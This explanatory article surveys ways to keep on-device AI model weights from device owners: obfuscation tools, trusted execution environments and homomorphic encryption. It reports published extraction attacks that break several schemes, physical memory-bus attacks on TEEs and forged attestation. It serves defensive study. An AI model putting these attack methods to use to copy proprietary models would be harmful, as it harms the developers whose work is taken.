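| Change | Why the answers stay the same |
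|---|---|
| Every layer gets a random name, such as "Tozwyu" | The new engine links each name to the right operation |
| The weights move from the model file into the engine's code | The engine multiplies by the same weights as before |
| The file gives false sizes for the data passing between layers | The engine doesn't use those sizes |
| The file lists extra connections between layers | The engine doesn't use them |
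| The file contains extra layers | Their output never reaches the answer |

Zhou and colleagues tried this on ten models, mostly for recognising images. The disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. They ran about 1 per cent slower and used about 20 per cent more memory. The app also grew by 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes, mainly because every renamed layer needs its own piece of code.

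The researchers then tried several automated attacks. Some converted the model to another format, one read the file's contents directly, and one looked for a similar model that anyone could download. Each succeeded on at least eight of the ten original models and on none of the disguised ones. Zhou and colleagues expected that an attacker would have to work through the engine's code instead, which would take "significant manual effort".

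An attacker could still find the disguised file by searching for words that commonly occur in model files. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) describes CustomDLCoder, a tool that removes the file altogether. The tool picks out the parts of TensorFlow Lite that a particular model needs and combines them with the model's weights and settings in a C++ program. The program does the same calculations as the original model, so its answers don't change. The keyword search found all 11 test models both in their ordinary form and after ModelObfuscator had disguised them, but it found none after CustomDLCoder had turned them into programs.

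This security measure made the software faster, though such measures usually slow it down. On a phone, the generated programs ran 24.3 per cent faster than the ordinary models and used 36 per cent less memory, because they don't have to read and interpret a model file. The main inconvenience is that the developer has to ship new program code to update the model.

All of these attacks examine stored files, but a user who controls the machine can also watch the model run. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this and tests it on models disguised by ModelObfuscator. The layers had meaningless names, but each still had to multiply by its correct weights. The program recovered 98.76 per cent of the weights, where a layer's weights counted as recovered only if they matched the originals to within 0.0001. It also distinguished real layers from decoys 99.89 per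 cent of the time.

The attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model. Fifteen months earlier, several of the same researchers had predicted that an attack would take significant manual effort. They were partly right, since somebody had to write the attack program, but that effort doesn't have to be repeated for every model.

### Keeping the weights disguised while the model runs

ModelObfuscator fails against this attack because its layers use the original weights. In response, Zhou and colleagues proposed a defence called DynaMO, which changes the weights and relies on a simple property of multiplication.

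Take a network with two layers and one weight in each, 4 and 5. Given the input 3, the first layer produces 12 and the second produces 60. Now double the first weight and halve the second:

| | First weight | Result of first layer | Second weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Disguised | 8 | 24 | 2.5 | 60 |

The first layer's result is twice what it should be, and the second layer's ordinary multiplication corrects it. Someone who finds the 8 can't tell from that number alone whether the original weight was 4, 16 or something else.

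Real layers have many weights and usually add constants called biases, so the biases of the first layer need doubling too. For weights W₁ and W₂, biases b₁ and b₂, and any factor a other than zero,

(1/a)W₂(aW₁x + ab₁) + b₂ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

This works for a linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, but most neural networks also contain nonlinear steps. One common step turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 6 into 6. Doubling would cause an error here, because a 4 would become 8, the step would reduce it to 6, and halving would give 3 instead of 4.

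DynaMO avoids the error by using factors between 0 and 1 and applying the cap again after the correction. With a factor of one half, a 4 becomes 2 and then returns to 4. A 10 becomes 5 and returns to 10, and the second cap then reduces it to 6, as the original network would have done.

DynaMO chooses the factors and the pairs of layers at random, and the correction may come several layers after the change. It also uses the decoy layers for part of the correction, so an attacker can no longer identify a decoy by removing it and checking whether the answer stays the same.

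Against DynaMO, the attack program recovered 52.52 per cent of the weights on average, down from 98.76 per cent. The rate ranged from 25 per cent for a very small model to 69 per cent for a larger one. The program identified only 0.5 per cent of the decoys.

DynaMO's models used an average of 74.8 megabytes of memory, 28.1 per cent more than the originals' 58.4. Most of the increase came from ModelObfuscator's older obfuscation techniques, which DynaMO also applies. Models obfuscated with ModelObfuscator alone used 72.8 megabytes, so changing the weights added only about 2 megabytes.

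The 52.52 per cent figure comes from one attack, which Zhou and colleagues had designed to expose the weaknesses of earlier obfuscation. A program designed to defeat DynaMO might recover more. ModelObfuscator stopped every attack in its first evaluation, but a different kind of attack later recovered nearly everything.

In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service*, a second group (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six other models. Using the same attack program, they recovered 51.6 per cent of the weights that DynaMO had disguised. The defence therefore seems to work about equally well on different models, at least against this program.

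The measured slowdowns were much less consistent. In Song and colleagues' test, ModelObfuscator made the models 61 per cent slower and DynaMO made them 86 per cent slower. The original evaluations had found slowdowns of 1 to 4 per cent. The two groups used different models and computers, which may explain part of the gap, but a developer should probably measure the slowdown on their own model before relying on either set of figures.

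### Making the answers depend on a key

A model obfuscated with ModelObfuscator, CustomDLCoder or DynaMO still gives correct answers to anyone who runs it. Song and colleagues object that a recipient can therefore pass it on to unlicensed users. Two other schemes try to prevent this by leaving something out of the model.

MMGuard, the research tool that ties a model to one app, subtracts a key from some of the weights. According to Hua, Li and Wang's *MMGuard*, the developer hashes a private message, and a random-number generator expands the hash into a key as large as the weights it will hide. If a weight is 4 and the matching number in the key is 7, the model file stores −3. The app adds the 7 back when it runs the model. An app with the wrong key might add 2 and get −1 instead of 4.

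Hua and colleagues want MMGuard's secret kept on a server or in TrustZone, the trusted area of many phone processors. MMGuard therefore doesn't rely on software alone.

After the delay at start-up, the tool added at most 16 milliseconds to each run of the model. Its developers report in a short description that it worked on 37 of 58 apps, while Huang and colleagues report 37 of 43, perhaps because the two accounts refer to different versions of the test. Both figures measure compatibility, not resistance to attack. Most failures came from file formats or types of model that the tool didn't support.

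The evidence on security is a demonstration with one image-recognition app. When the researchers copied the model into another app without the key, the model classified a picture of a table and chairs as a purse. The demonstration doesn't test an attacker who studies the original app while it runs, when the key and the stored numbers combine into the correct weights.

Song and colleagues' own scheme, KeyObf, adds a key to DynaMO's method. Suppose the developer multiplies a layer's weights by 0.25, so that a later layer has to multiply by 4 to correct the result. KeyObf splits the 4 into 0.2 and 20. It stores the 0.2 in the model and leaves out the 20, which the engine needs to complete the correction:

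0.2 × 20 = 4.

Each licensed user gets the missing numbers in a separate file, encrypted with that user's own key. The developer can add a user by issuing another file, without changing the model. With the right key, the six test models averaged 71.38 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.39 before. Without it, the engine did not run them. The average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds, although the key accounted for only about 1 millisecond of the increase.

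The researchers also simulated an attacker who had got past the engine's check but didn't have the missing numbers. Without them, the model gave useless answers. The researchers then used a search program to try different values and measure the model's errors. With 10 numbers missing, the search restored at least 90 per cent of the original accuracy in all three trials. With 22 missing, it did so in one of three trials, and with 44 or more it never did. Each search stopped after 2,000 attempts, so a longer search might get further.

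The key controls who can use the model, but it doesn't help hide the weights. The attack program recovered 48.9 per cent of them whether or not the model had a key.

KeyObf also assumes that licensed users don't share their keys. That may be reasonable for a company that has signed a contract, but it is much less so for a phone owner, who must have a valid key for the app to work and may be the person the developer distrusts. Although users have different keys, their files all contain the same missing numbers, so one dishonest user could undermine the protection for everyone.

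### The disguised parts still have to work together

Huang and colleagues identify a general limit of model obfuscation. A developer can rename the layers, scale the weights or keep part of the model elsewhere, but the pieces must still combine into the original function whenever the model answers a legitimate user. This leaves traces in the running program that someone may be able to use to reconstruct the model.

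DynaMO avoids part of this problem. The argument about font locks began with the premise that a program must recover the readable data to do its job, but the disguised network in the example never recovers the 4 and the 5. It uses 8 and 2.5, which produce the same answers and so are just as useful to someone who only wants the answers.

The share of original weights recovered is an imperfect measure of protection, because a copy might be useless with half of the original weights or work perfectly with none of them.

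Recovery can still be hard despite this limit, because a program can contain the right function in a form that is very hard to untangle. Cryptographers have studied kinds of obfuscation that come with proofs of what they hide. But the proofs behind DynaMO's and KeyObf's changes to the weights establish only that the answers stay the same, not that the weights stay hidden.

Even so, these schemes are harder to undo than font obfuscation. EOT scrambles every font with the same published byte, and EPUB and Word documents contain everything a program needs to work out the key. One small converter can therefore restore any font in a given format. Obfuscation tools for models make random choices that the developer doesn't publish. ModelObfuscator records its choices in a file that stays on the developer's computer, so an attacker can't look them up in the app.

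But the app also has to work without that record, and the attack program didn't need it. The ten test models had different random names, but their engines used the weights in much the same way, so one program could attack them all. Randomness also doesn't help much after the first successful attack if every user of an app receives the same disguised model, because one extracted copy can serve them all.

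### How would anyone measure the added cost?

The best argument for obfuscation is that it stops easy attacks with little overhead. Someone who wants to collect models from thousands of apps will probably rely on keyword searches and format converters, and the tests show that obfuscation can defeat both. It also complements encryption, because an attacker who decrypts the file still faces a disguised model. For the same reason, some schemes that split a model between a TEE and an accelerator obfuscate the weights they send to the accelerator.

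Heavy obfuscation can delay experts too. Pastuszak couldn't recover the key to Apple's encrypted models from FairPlay, although Apple had obfuscated the program that handles the key rather than the model itself.

None of this quantifies the work that obfuscation adds for an attacker. As an invented example, an expert might need 500 hours to write an attack program and 15 minutes to run it on each model. Extracting one model would then take just over 500 hours, but extracting 1,000 would take an average of 45 minutes each. A useful study would therefore measure the first extraction separately from later ones. The 5 to 20 minutes that Zhou and colleagues reported is the time for a later extraction.

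A study could give skilled teams the same model with and without obfuscation, and record how many hours they needed to get a copy that gave correct answers outside its app. The code for ModelObfuscator, CustomDLCoder and DynaMO is public, so the teams should know how the obfuscation works, as experts do when they test a cipher. They would also need much more than the two hours per app that Sun and colleagues allowed in their survey of encrypted models, which is enough to find weak protection but not to measure strong protection.

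The research on Denuvo, a protection system for computer games, used a more natural measure, the time between a game's release and its first crack. It covered many games, and the attackers were real pirates with their own reasons to persist. Similar figures for on-device models would be harder to collect, because pirates usually publish a cracked game at once, while a company that has copied a rival's model for its own product has good reason to hide it.

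## Can trusted hardware keep weights from the device's owner?

Obfuscation leaves the disguised weights where the phone's owner can inspect them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of some processors, hides its code and data even from the operating system. The phone still decrypts the model, but inside the TEE, where the owner can't normally read it.

Researchers have built several systems that use trusted hardware to protect AI models' weights, and the best of them should stop an owner who attacks with software alone. An owner who opens the device and attaches equipment to its memory is much harder to stop, and chip makers generally don't promise protection against such attacks.

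### From the hardware key to the answer

Many phones have a TEE called TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm. It divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world, which runs a small separate operating system and a few trusted programs. The secure world can read all of the phone's memory, but the hardware stops the normal world from reading memory marked as secure, even if someone has taken over Android.

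Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ASGARD*, describe how a model gets into a TEE and back out as answers. Their system uses a protected virtual machine instead of the secure world, but the order of events is typical:

1. **Start-up.** The processor checks the signature on the first program it runs, that program checks the next, and so on. This ensures that the software guarding the TEE is the manufacturer's own.
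2. **Hardware keys.** The phone creates the TEE and gives it two secret keys, one for proving its identity and one for encrypting files it wants to store.
3. **Attestation.** The TEE uses its identity key to sign a statement about itself, and the developer's server checks the signature.
4. **Delivery.** The server and the TEE set up an encrypted connection that the rest of the phone can't read, and the server sends the model through it.
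5. **Decryption.** The TEE holds the readable weights in its own memory. Before shutting down, it encrypts them with its storage key and leaves the result in ordinary storage, so it doesn't need the server next time.
6. **Output.** An app passes in a picture or a question, and the TEE returns only the answer.

Other systems deliver the model differently. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the phone downloads an encrypted model in the ordinary way and only the key has to travel through the protected connection. *TZ-LLM* stores the model's key on the phone, encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects, so an owner who copies everything in storage gets the model and its key only in encrypted form.

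An ordinary app lacks attestation, so a server that sends it a key has no good way to check whether someone is inspecting the app at the time. Moon and colleagues' TEE starts only if the phone is genuine, the developer has signed the program inside, and the manufacturer's lock on the start-up software is still in place. An owner who removes that lock to install his own operating system therefore loses access to the model instead of exposing it.

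All this depends on the identity key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it could sign a false statement on an ordinary computer, and the server would send the model there.

### The whole model inside

TrustZone usually has too little secure memory for the obvious design, which is to run the entire model in the TEE. It was designed for small jobs such as protecting keys. According to Moon and colleagues, its secure memory is typically 10 to 32 megabytes, while a language model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight.

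The secure world also can't normally use the phone's accelerator. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting slowdown with an 8-billion-weight model and a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Processing the prompt took about 2 seconds with the accelerator and 30 seconds without it.

Getting enough protected memory is also slow. TrustZone can protect only a few regions of memory, and each must be one continuous block, so the phone must first move other data out of the way. *TZ-LLM* found that preparing an 8-billion-weight model in the secure world added 11.6 seconds before it could start on a prompt, of which decryption took only 0.9 seconds.

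A language model works through its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM hides most of the delay by loading and decrypting later layers while the phone computes earlier ones. It also lets the secure world borrow the accelerator. The driver, the software that operates the accelerator, has about 60,000 lines of code, and any mistake in it could create a vulnerability in the TEE if it ran there. TZ-LLM therefore leaves scheduling and power management in the normal world and moves only about 1,000 lines into the TEE.

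With these changes, protection made users wait 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer for the first token and slowed the rest of the answer by 1.3 to 4.9 per cent, compared with an unprotected model that also loaded its layers on the fly. The increase in the wait for the first token would be larger if the comparison were with a model already in memory.

The fixed order is also a limitation. Some models, such as Apple's 20-billion-weight model, select which groups of weights to use for each prompt. TZ-LLM can't predict which groups the model will select, so it loads them all.

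FlexServe, by Wu and colleagues, uses a small program beneath the operating system to hide individual pages of memory wherever they are, so it doesn't need to find an unbroken block. The TZ-LLM team had considered and rejected this approach because the extra checks slowed ordinary apps by 2 per cent on average and by almost 10 per cent in the worst case. FlexServe switches the checks off when no protected model is running. It produced the first token about ten times as fast as a plain TrustZone version, and 2.4 times as fast as one with the accelerator and on-the-fly loading. Other apps kept 97.2 per cent of their normal speed.

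ASGARD's virtual machine uses the accelerator directly and can run the manufacturer's driver unchanged. Moon and colleagues tested it on smaller models, for tasks such as recognising objects, and found almost no slowdown. One model ran 1.36 per cent faster than its unprotected version because they had reorganised its work to cut interruptions from 13 to 2.

All three teams used development boards, not phones that people can buy. They also assume slightly different attackers. TZ-LLM explicitly includes a curious owner who has jailbroken the phone. Moon and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all the ordinary software. Wu and colleagues assume that the phone starts with an uncompromised operating system that someone compromises later, which describes malware better than an owner. None of the three designs covers physical attacks or side channels (indirect leaks through things like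 timing).

### Part of the model inside

If the TEE is too small or too slow for the whole model, a developer can put only the most sensitive part there. DarkneTZ, an early design, kept the last layers in TrustZone because they reveal the most about individual training examples. The earlier layers ran outside it, unprotected. This makes some sense for protecting the people in the training data, but it gives the phone's owner most of the weights.

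*NNSplitter* (2023) takes the idea much further by corrupting a few hundred carefully chosen weights and storing the corrections in the TEE. In one test, altering 300 weights reduced an image model's accuracy to 10.23 per cent on a task with ten possible answers, about the same as guessing, and the TEE had to store only 301 numbers.

The scheme resembles EPUB's font scrambling but keeps the key in a much safer place. However, it alters only a few weights and leaves the rest correct. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) point out in *MirageNet* that the altered weights tend to stand out from the normal pattern of trained weights. An attacker who finds them can retrain just those few and get a nearly perfect copy. Zheng and colleagues are promoting a rival scheme, but their objection seems sound.

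*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) examined earlier ways of dividing a model, found them insecure and proposed TEESlice. With TEESlice, the developer decides what to hide before training rather than after, and trains the model so that everything learned from private data ends up in separate pieces. Those pieces go into the TEE, and the weights left outside reveal nothing private. This suits a company that has adapted a public model, but not one that trained its whole model in private, because that model has no public part to leave outside.

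*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar thinking to adapters, small sets of extra weights that hold what a large model has learned from a company's own data. Putting every adapter in the TEE is slow, because data must keep passing in and out. AegisGuard estimates which adapters would help a thief most and shields only those. The assumed attacker is the end user, who can see everything outside the TEE. Leaving the other adapters unshielded is safe only if the estimate also holds for attacks nobody has tried yet.

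### Disguised weights on the accelerator

In a third design, the ordinary accelerator does nearly all the arithmetic but never receives the true weights. The TEE disguises them first and corrects the results afterward.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how this works. Its weights are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | 1 |
| Second input | 1 | 4 |

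For the inputs 1 and 2, column 1 gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and column 2 gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9.

The TEE disguises the layer by doubling column 1, tripling column 2 and swapping them. The accelerator receives the columns (3, 12) and (6, 2).

| Step | Where it happens | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the disguised columns | Accelerator | 27 | 10 |
| Swap the results back | TEE | 10 | 27 |
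| Divide by 2 and by 3 | TEE | 5 | 9 |

In such a small layer, the TEE saves hardly any work. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the accelerator performs a million multiplications and the TEE only 1,000 divisions. (Real systems also mask the inputs, which the example leaves out.)

DynaMO, the software-only tool, scales weights in a similar way, but it makes its corrections in the app, where the owner can watch them. Here the factors 2 and 3 never leave the TEE.

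### Why simple disguises failed

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in most of these schemes. Companies usually build a language model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it a little further on their own data. This changes most weights only slightly.

Each column of weights defines an arrow. The column (3, 1) goes three steps across and one up. Doubling it gives (6, 2), which is twice as long but points the same way. Swapping columns doesn't change any arrow's direction either. If the public model has a column of roughly (3.1, 0.9), the disguised column (6, 2) is clearly derived from it. Matches are even clearer in real models, because their columns contain hundreds of numbers and two unrelated arrows of that size hardly ever point in nearly the same direction.

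Wang and colleagues used this to undo five published schemes on four models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They matched more than 98 per cent of the columns correctly, then estimated the remaining unknowns from a small sample of the protected model's answers. The copies scored 1.67 times as high as copies made from answers alone. The figure was 1.70 for models with no disguise, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

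The attack requires a public model from which the protected one was derived, so it would not work against a developer that trained its model privately from the start and never published a relative of it.

Of the nine schemes that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only GroupCover changes the directions of the weight matrix's column vectors. It mixes the columns within a group, so each disguised column combines several original ones. But unmixing the results takes a lot of multiplication, which is the work these schemes are meant to move out of the TEE.

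### ArrowCloak and the attacks on it

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows with less computation. It adds a different multiple of one secret arrow to each column. In the small example, the secret arrow could be the sum of the two columns, (4, 5). The TEE doubles column 1 as before and adds the secret arrow once, which gives (10, 7). It triples column 2 and adds the secret arrow twice, which gives (11, 22), so both columns now point in new directions.

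After swapping the columns, the TEE sends them to the accelerator, which returns 55 and 24. The TEE swaps these back to 24 and 55. It also multiplies the inputs by the secret arrow, 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 14, and subtracts 14 from the first result and 28 from the second. Dividing the remaining 10 and 27 by 2 and 3 gives 5 and 9 again.

In general, if w is a column, v the secret arrow, x the input, and p and q the secret multiples for that column,

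disguised column = pw + qv,

true result = (disguised result − q(x · v)) / p.

The TEE calculates x · v only once for the whole layer, so the correction takes little computation. Wang and colleagues' own attack did little better against ArrowCloak than against a model entirely inside a TEE. On a computer with SGX, Intel's TEE, ArrowCloak was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model inside the TEE.

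About a year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, without needing any output from the protected models. The secret arrow hides the direction of any single column, but it is present in all of them. By comparing hundreds of columns, Liu and colleagues estimated the component common to all of them and removed it. They matched at least 99.92 per cent of the columns, and their copies of three classification models agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs.

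Wang and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security, based on Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be very hard. They rewrote ArrowCloak's equation so that it resembled this problem. Liu and colleagues object that an easy problem can resemble a hard one, so the resemblance does not show that ArrowCloak is hard to break. To show that, Wang and colleagues would have had to prove that any method of breaking ArrowCloak would also solve Learning with Errors.

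Liu and colleagues tested whether more secret arrows would help, using between 64 and 512 of them on BERT-base in a task with two possible answers. With 64, the copy still agreed with the original on 95.53 per cent of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05 per cent, no better than chance, although the attack could still match nearly all the columns.

So very heavy masking did spoil the copy, but the cost defeats the purpose. Many of BERT-base's layers have 768 inputs and 768 outputs. Correcting for 512 secret arrows in such a layer takes about

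2 × 768 × 512 ≈ 786,000

multiplications for each input, while the layer itself takes only 768 × 768 ≈ 590,000. The TEE might as well run the layer.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a more general result in September. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* shows that many published disguises combine four operations: reordering columns, scaling them, altering a few scattered weights, and adding a pattern that the columns share. Every combination left enough of the original directions for a single attack to produce good copies. The attack worked against ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO.

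Some TEEs change how they disguise the weights every few rounds so that the owner can't study one version for long. But the underlying weights stay the same, so each change gives the owner another view of them, and this attack combines the views. Zhou, Li and colleagues propose two further operations that reduced the quality of the attack's copies, on average, to about what an attacker could get from the model's answers alone. They tested these operations only against their existing attack, without adapting it to the new defence, and don't claim that the defence is secure in general.

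### Stronger disguises

Amulet disguises the weights more thoroughly by multiplying them on both sides by random matrices, which mixes rows as well as columns. It also keeps the data masked throughout the network, so the TEE only has to mask the input and unmask the output, however many layers there are. Mao and colleagues give a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals.

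Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, so a two-second answer would take about six to ten seconds. This is still eight or nine times as fast as running the whole model inside the TEE. The largest model tested was GPT-2, which is old and small by current standards. It would also be good for other cryptographers to check the proof, given what happened to ArrowCloak's security argument.

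MirageNet splits the weights of image models into pieces and adds decoys. Suppose the true weight is 7, which is 1 + 3 × 2. The accelerator multiplies the input by 1, 2 and a decoy, say 5. For the input 10, it returns 10, 20 and 50. The TEE stores the formula for combining the real pieces, so it discards the 50 and calculates 10 + 3 × 20 = 70. Many weights share the same pieces, which limits the extra computation.

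Zheng and colleagues report that the attacks they tried on MirageNet did no better than random guessing. ArrowCloak also did well against the attacks its designers tried. MirageNet prepares some of its masks in advance to save time, a practice that *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies as a source of weakness in such schemes.

Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that the secure schemes are slow and the fast ones are insecure. They were introducing their own scheme, which they hoped would be both secure and fast, but the record so far supports their assessment.

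### Which devices have the hardware?

Nobody would need to disguise the weights if the accelerator had its own protected memory. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips have such memory. Liu and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that mature support was still largely confined to NVIDIA's recent server chips, and Mao and colleagues note that most of the newer trusted execution environments with large secure memories aren't available on phones or laptops.

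Phones have accelerators, but according to Wu and colleagues, existing phones always assign them to the normal world. Although TrustZone can move an accelerator between worlds, the driver's record of what the accelerator is doing doesn't move with it. Manufacturers therefore assign the accelerator to one world when the phone starts, and they choose the normal world because ordinary apps such as the camera also need the accelerator. Arm has designed a successor to this arrangement, the Confidential Compute Architecture, but Moon and colleagues could find no hardware that had it when they published in early 2025.

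FlexServe and ASGARD show that manufacturers could protect accelerators on existing kinds of chip. An app developer can't do this alone, because both systems need changes beneath the operating system. This favours companies such as Apple and Google, which control the system software as well as the model. According to Moon and colleagues, as of 2025 developers had not adopted the TEE-based schemes researchers proposed for protecting models.

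Trusted hardware has become less available on PCs. Intel used to include SGX in many consumer processors, and software for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs relied on it for copy protection. Intel then dropped SGX from its newer consumer chips while keeping it for servers, so that software can't play those discs on many newer PCs. A model developer that had relied on SGX would have had the same problem. ArrowCloak's speed test used SGX, which most new home computers don't have.

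### Owners with a screwdriver

Malware can run any software it likes, but it can't open the case. A phone's owner can do both. The designs make different assumptions about the attacker:

| Scheme | What the TEE hides | Assumed attacker | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Whole model | Owner or malware that controls the operating system | Physical attacks, side channels |
| FlexServe | Whole model | Someone who compromises the operating system after start-up | Physical attacks, side channels |
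| ASGARD | Whole model | Someone who controls all ordinary software | Physical attacks, side channels |
| AegisGuard | The most sensitive adapters | End user who sees everything outside the TEE | Weights outside the TEE |
| ArrowCloak | The recipe for the disguise | Owner who runs the system as intended but records everything outside the TEE | Any access to the TEE |
| Amulet | The recipe for the disguise | Owner who controls everything outside the TEE, including the hardware | Any access to the TEE |
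| MirageNet | The recipe for the disguise | Someone who sees everything outside the TEE and has up to 10 per cent of the training data | Any access to the TEE |

Amulet's attacker sounds the strongest because he controls the device's hardware, but Amulet assumes that he can't get into the TEE or its memory. If he could, disguising the weights wouldn't protect them, because the TEE has the original weights when it creates the disguised ones.

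In 2025, three research projects showed that someone with access to the hardware can get into some TEEs cheaply. All three concerned servers, whose processors encrypt the TEE's memory so that anyone tapping the connection between processor and memory sees only scrambled data.

For the Battering RAM attack, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a small module that sits between the processor and its memory and, according to KU Leuven, costs less than 50 euros. On Intel machines, they could read protected data and write their own data into protected programs, The Hacker News (2025) reported. They could also insert hidden backdoors into a protected virtual machine on AMD machines.

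WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only monitored the memory traffic, but recovered some protected data from patterns in its encrypted form. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the hardware for the two attacks at between 50 and 1,000 dollars, not counting the time of the specialists who designed them. Earlier estimates for equipment of this kind had run to about 170,000 dollars.

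Both projects targeted DDR4, an older type of memory, and the Intel chips they affected were third-generation Xeon server chips. In October 2025 the WireTap team followed with TEE.fail, which targeted the newer DDR5 and affected later Xeon generations and AMD's server chips. The researchers also extracted attestation keys, which let them run work on an unprotected NVIDIA GPU while attesting that it was protected. A developer's server that trusted this attestation would have sent its model to the attacker.

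The chip makers didn't dispute the findings. Intel's announcement about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning its security promises don't cover them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. The Hacker News reported that Arm's response to Battering RAM also treated physical attacks as out of scope.

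That is a fairly reasonable position for a data centre, where an attacker has to get past guards and cameras to touch a server. It is much less reassuring for an on-device model, because a phone's owner can take the phone apart at home, unobserved and for as long as he likes.

None of the three projects attacked a phone. A phone's memory is usually soldered next to the processor or stacked on top of it, so inserting a module is harder than in a server with removable memory. But TrustZone doesn't require the phone to encrypt that memory. *TZ-LLM* gives this as its reason for leaving out physical attacks, and suggests that future hardware could deal with them. Until then, someone who managed to read a phone's secure memory might find the weights unencrypted.

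A TEE can still make the first extraction much harder, because taking a phone apart and reading its memory requires skills and equipment that few people have. But an attacker can choose the phone with the weakest hardware security. If the attacker extracts an attestation key and uses it to get the weights, the developer can stop accepting that key after discovering the theft, but can't take back weights that its server has already sent.

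## Could the weights stay encrypted while the model runs, and would that be enough?

Every defence so far has either let the device recover the readable weights or only disguised them. But since 2009, cryptographers have known how to do long calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If a phone could run a model this way, its owner could watch every step without seeing the weights.

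### Arithmetic on encrypted weights

The technique is called homomorphic encryption. A toy version needs only multiplication and remainders. Suppose a model has two weights, 4 and 5, and the developer chooses 1,001 as the secret key. To encrypt a weight, the developer adds a random multiple of the key:

| | Weight | Random multiple of the key | Encrypted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 × 1,001 | 7,011 |
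| Second | 5 | 3 × 1,001 | 3,008 |

The phone receives only the last column. For the inputs 3 and 2, it calculates

3 × 7,011 + 2 × 3,008 = 27,049.

Anyone with the key can divide this by 1,001 and keep the remainder, 22. The original weights give the same answer, since 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. For weights w₁ and w₂, inputs x₁ and x₂, key p and random numbers r₁ and r₂,

x₁(w₁ + r₁p) + x₂(w₂ + r₂p) = (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂) + (x₁r₁ + x₂r₂)p.

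The last term is a multiple of the key, so it adds nothing to the remainder. The remainder is correct as long as the true answer is a whole number from 0 to 1,000. Multiplying two encrypted numbers also works. For example, 7,011 × 3,008 leaves a remainder of 20, which is 4 × 5.

This toy would be easy to break, so real schemes add a small random error to each number. The errors grow as the calculation goes on, and the software has to refresh the encrypted numbers before the errors make the answer unusable. This slow step is called bootstrapping. CKKS, the scheme used in most of the recent work on language models, also can't directly divide or compute exponentials, and language models need both. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) published an open-source system that runs the language model Llama 3 on encrypted input. It approximates such functions with additions and multiplications.

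### Who opens the answer?

The phone in the example ends up with 27,049, which is useless to its owner without the key that turns it into 22. If the developer puts the key on the phone, the owner can also use it to decrypt the weights, because dividing 7,011 by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 4.

Alternatively, the developer can keep the key. *slytHErin* (Intoci, Sav and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for phones and smartwatches, and for customers who want to try a model before buying it. The customer's device runs the encrypted model on unencrypted data and sends the encrypted answer to the developer, who decrypts and returns it. An extra step prevents the developer from learning the answer. An earlier design, *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also sends encrypted results to a separate decryption agent.

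Both designs need a connection for every answer, so an offline phone can't get a readable one. The owner's data stays private, but the developer has to run a server again, which on-device models were partly meant to avoid. Intoci and colleagues also assume that both sides follow the protocol, but someone who wants to copy the model may not.

A developer could put the key in a TEE on the phone and have the TEE decrypt only the answers. That would work offline, but the weights would again be only as safe as the hardware. If the TEE can run the whole model itself, the encrypted arithmetic adds a lot of computation for little benefit.

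### How slow is it?

Most recent research on homomorphic encryption for language models has the opposite purpose, which is to hide a user's question from a cloud server. The servers in Fan and colleagues' work and in *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both have the weights in readable form.

Encrypting the weights instead of the user's data would probably be slower. The first layer would turn the user's readable data into encrypted results, and every later layer would have to multiply those by encrypted weights. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Published speeds are therefore likely to overstate how fast the method would be at protecting weights.

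*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that divides the work among several graphics chips and has some of the fastest times for reading a prompt. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures how long it takes to write a reply, one token at a time. All the times below are for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
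| Fan and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Write one token | One A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes |
| Yu and colleagues | Write one token | Server processor | 2.3 to 2.5 hours |

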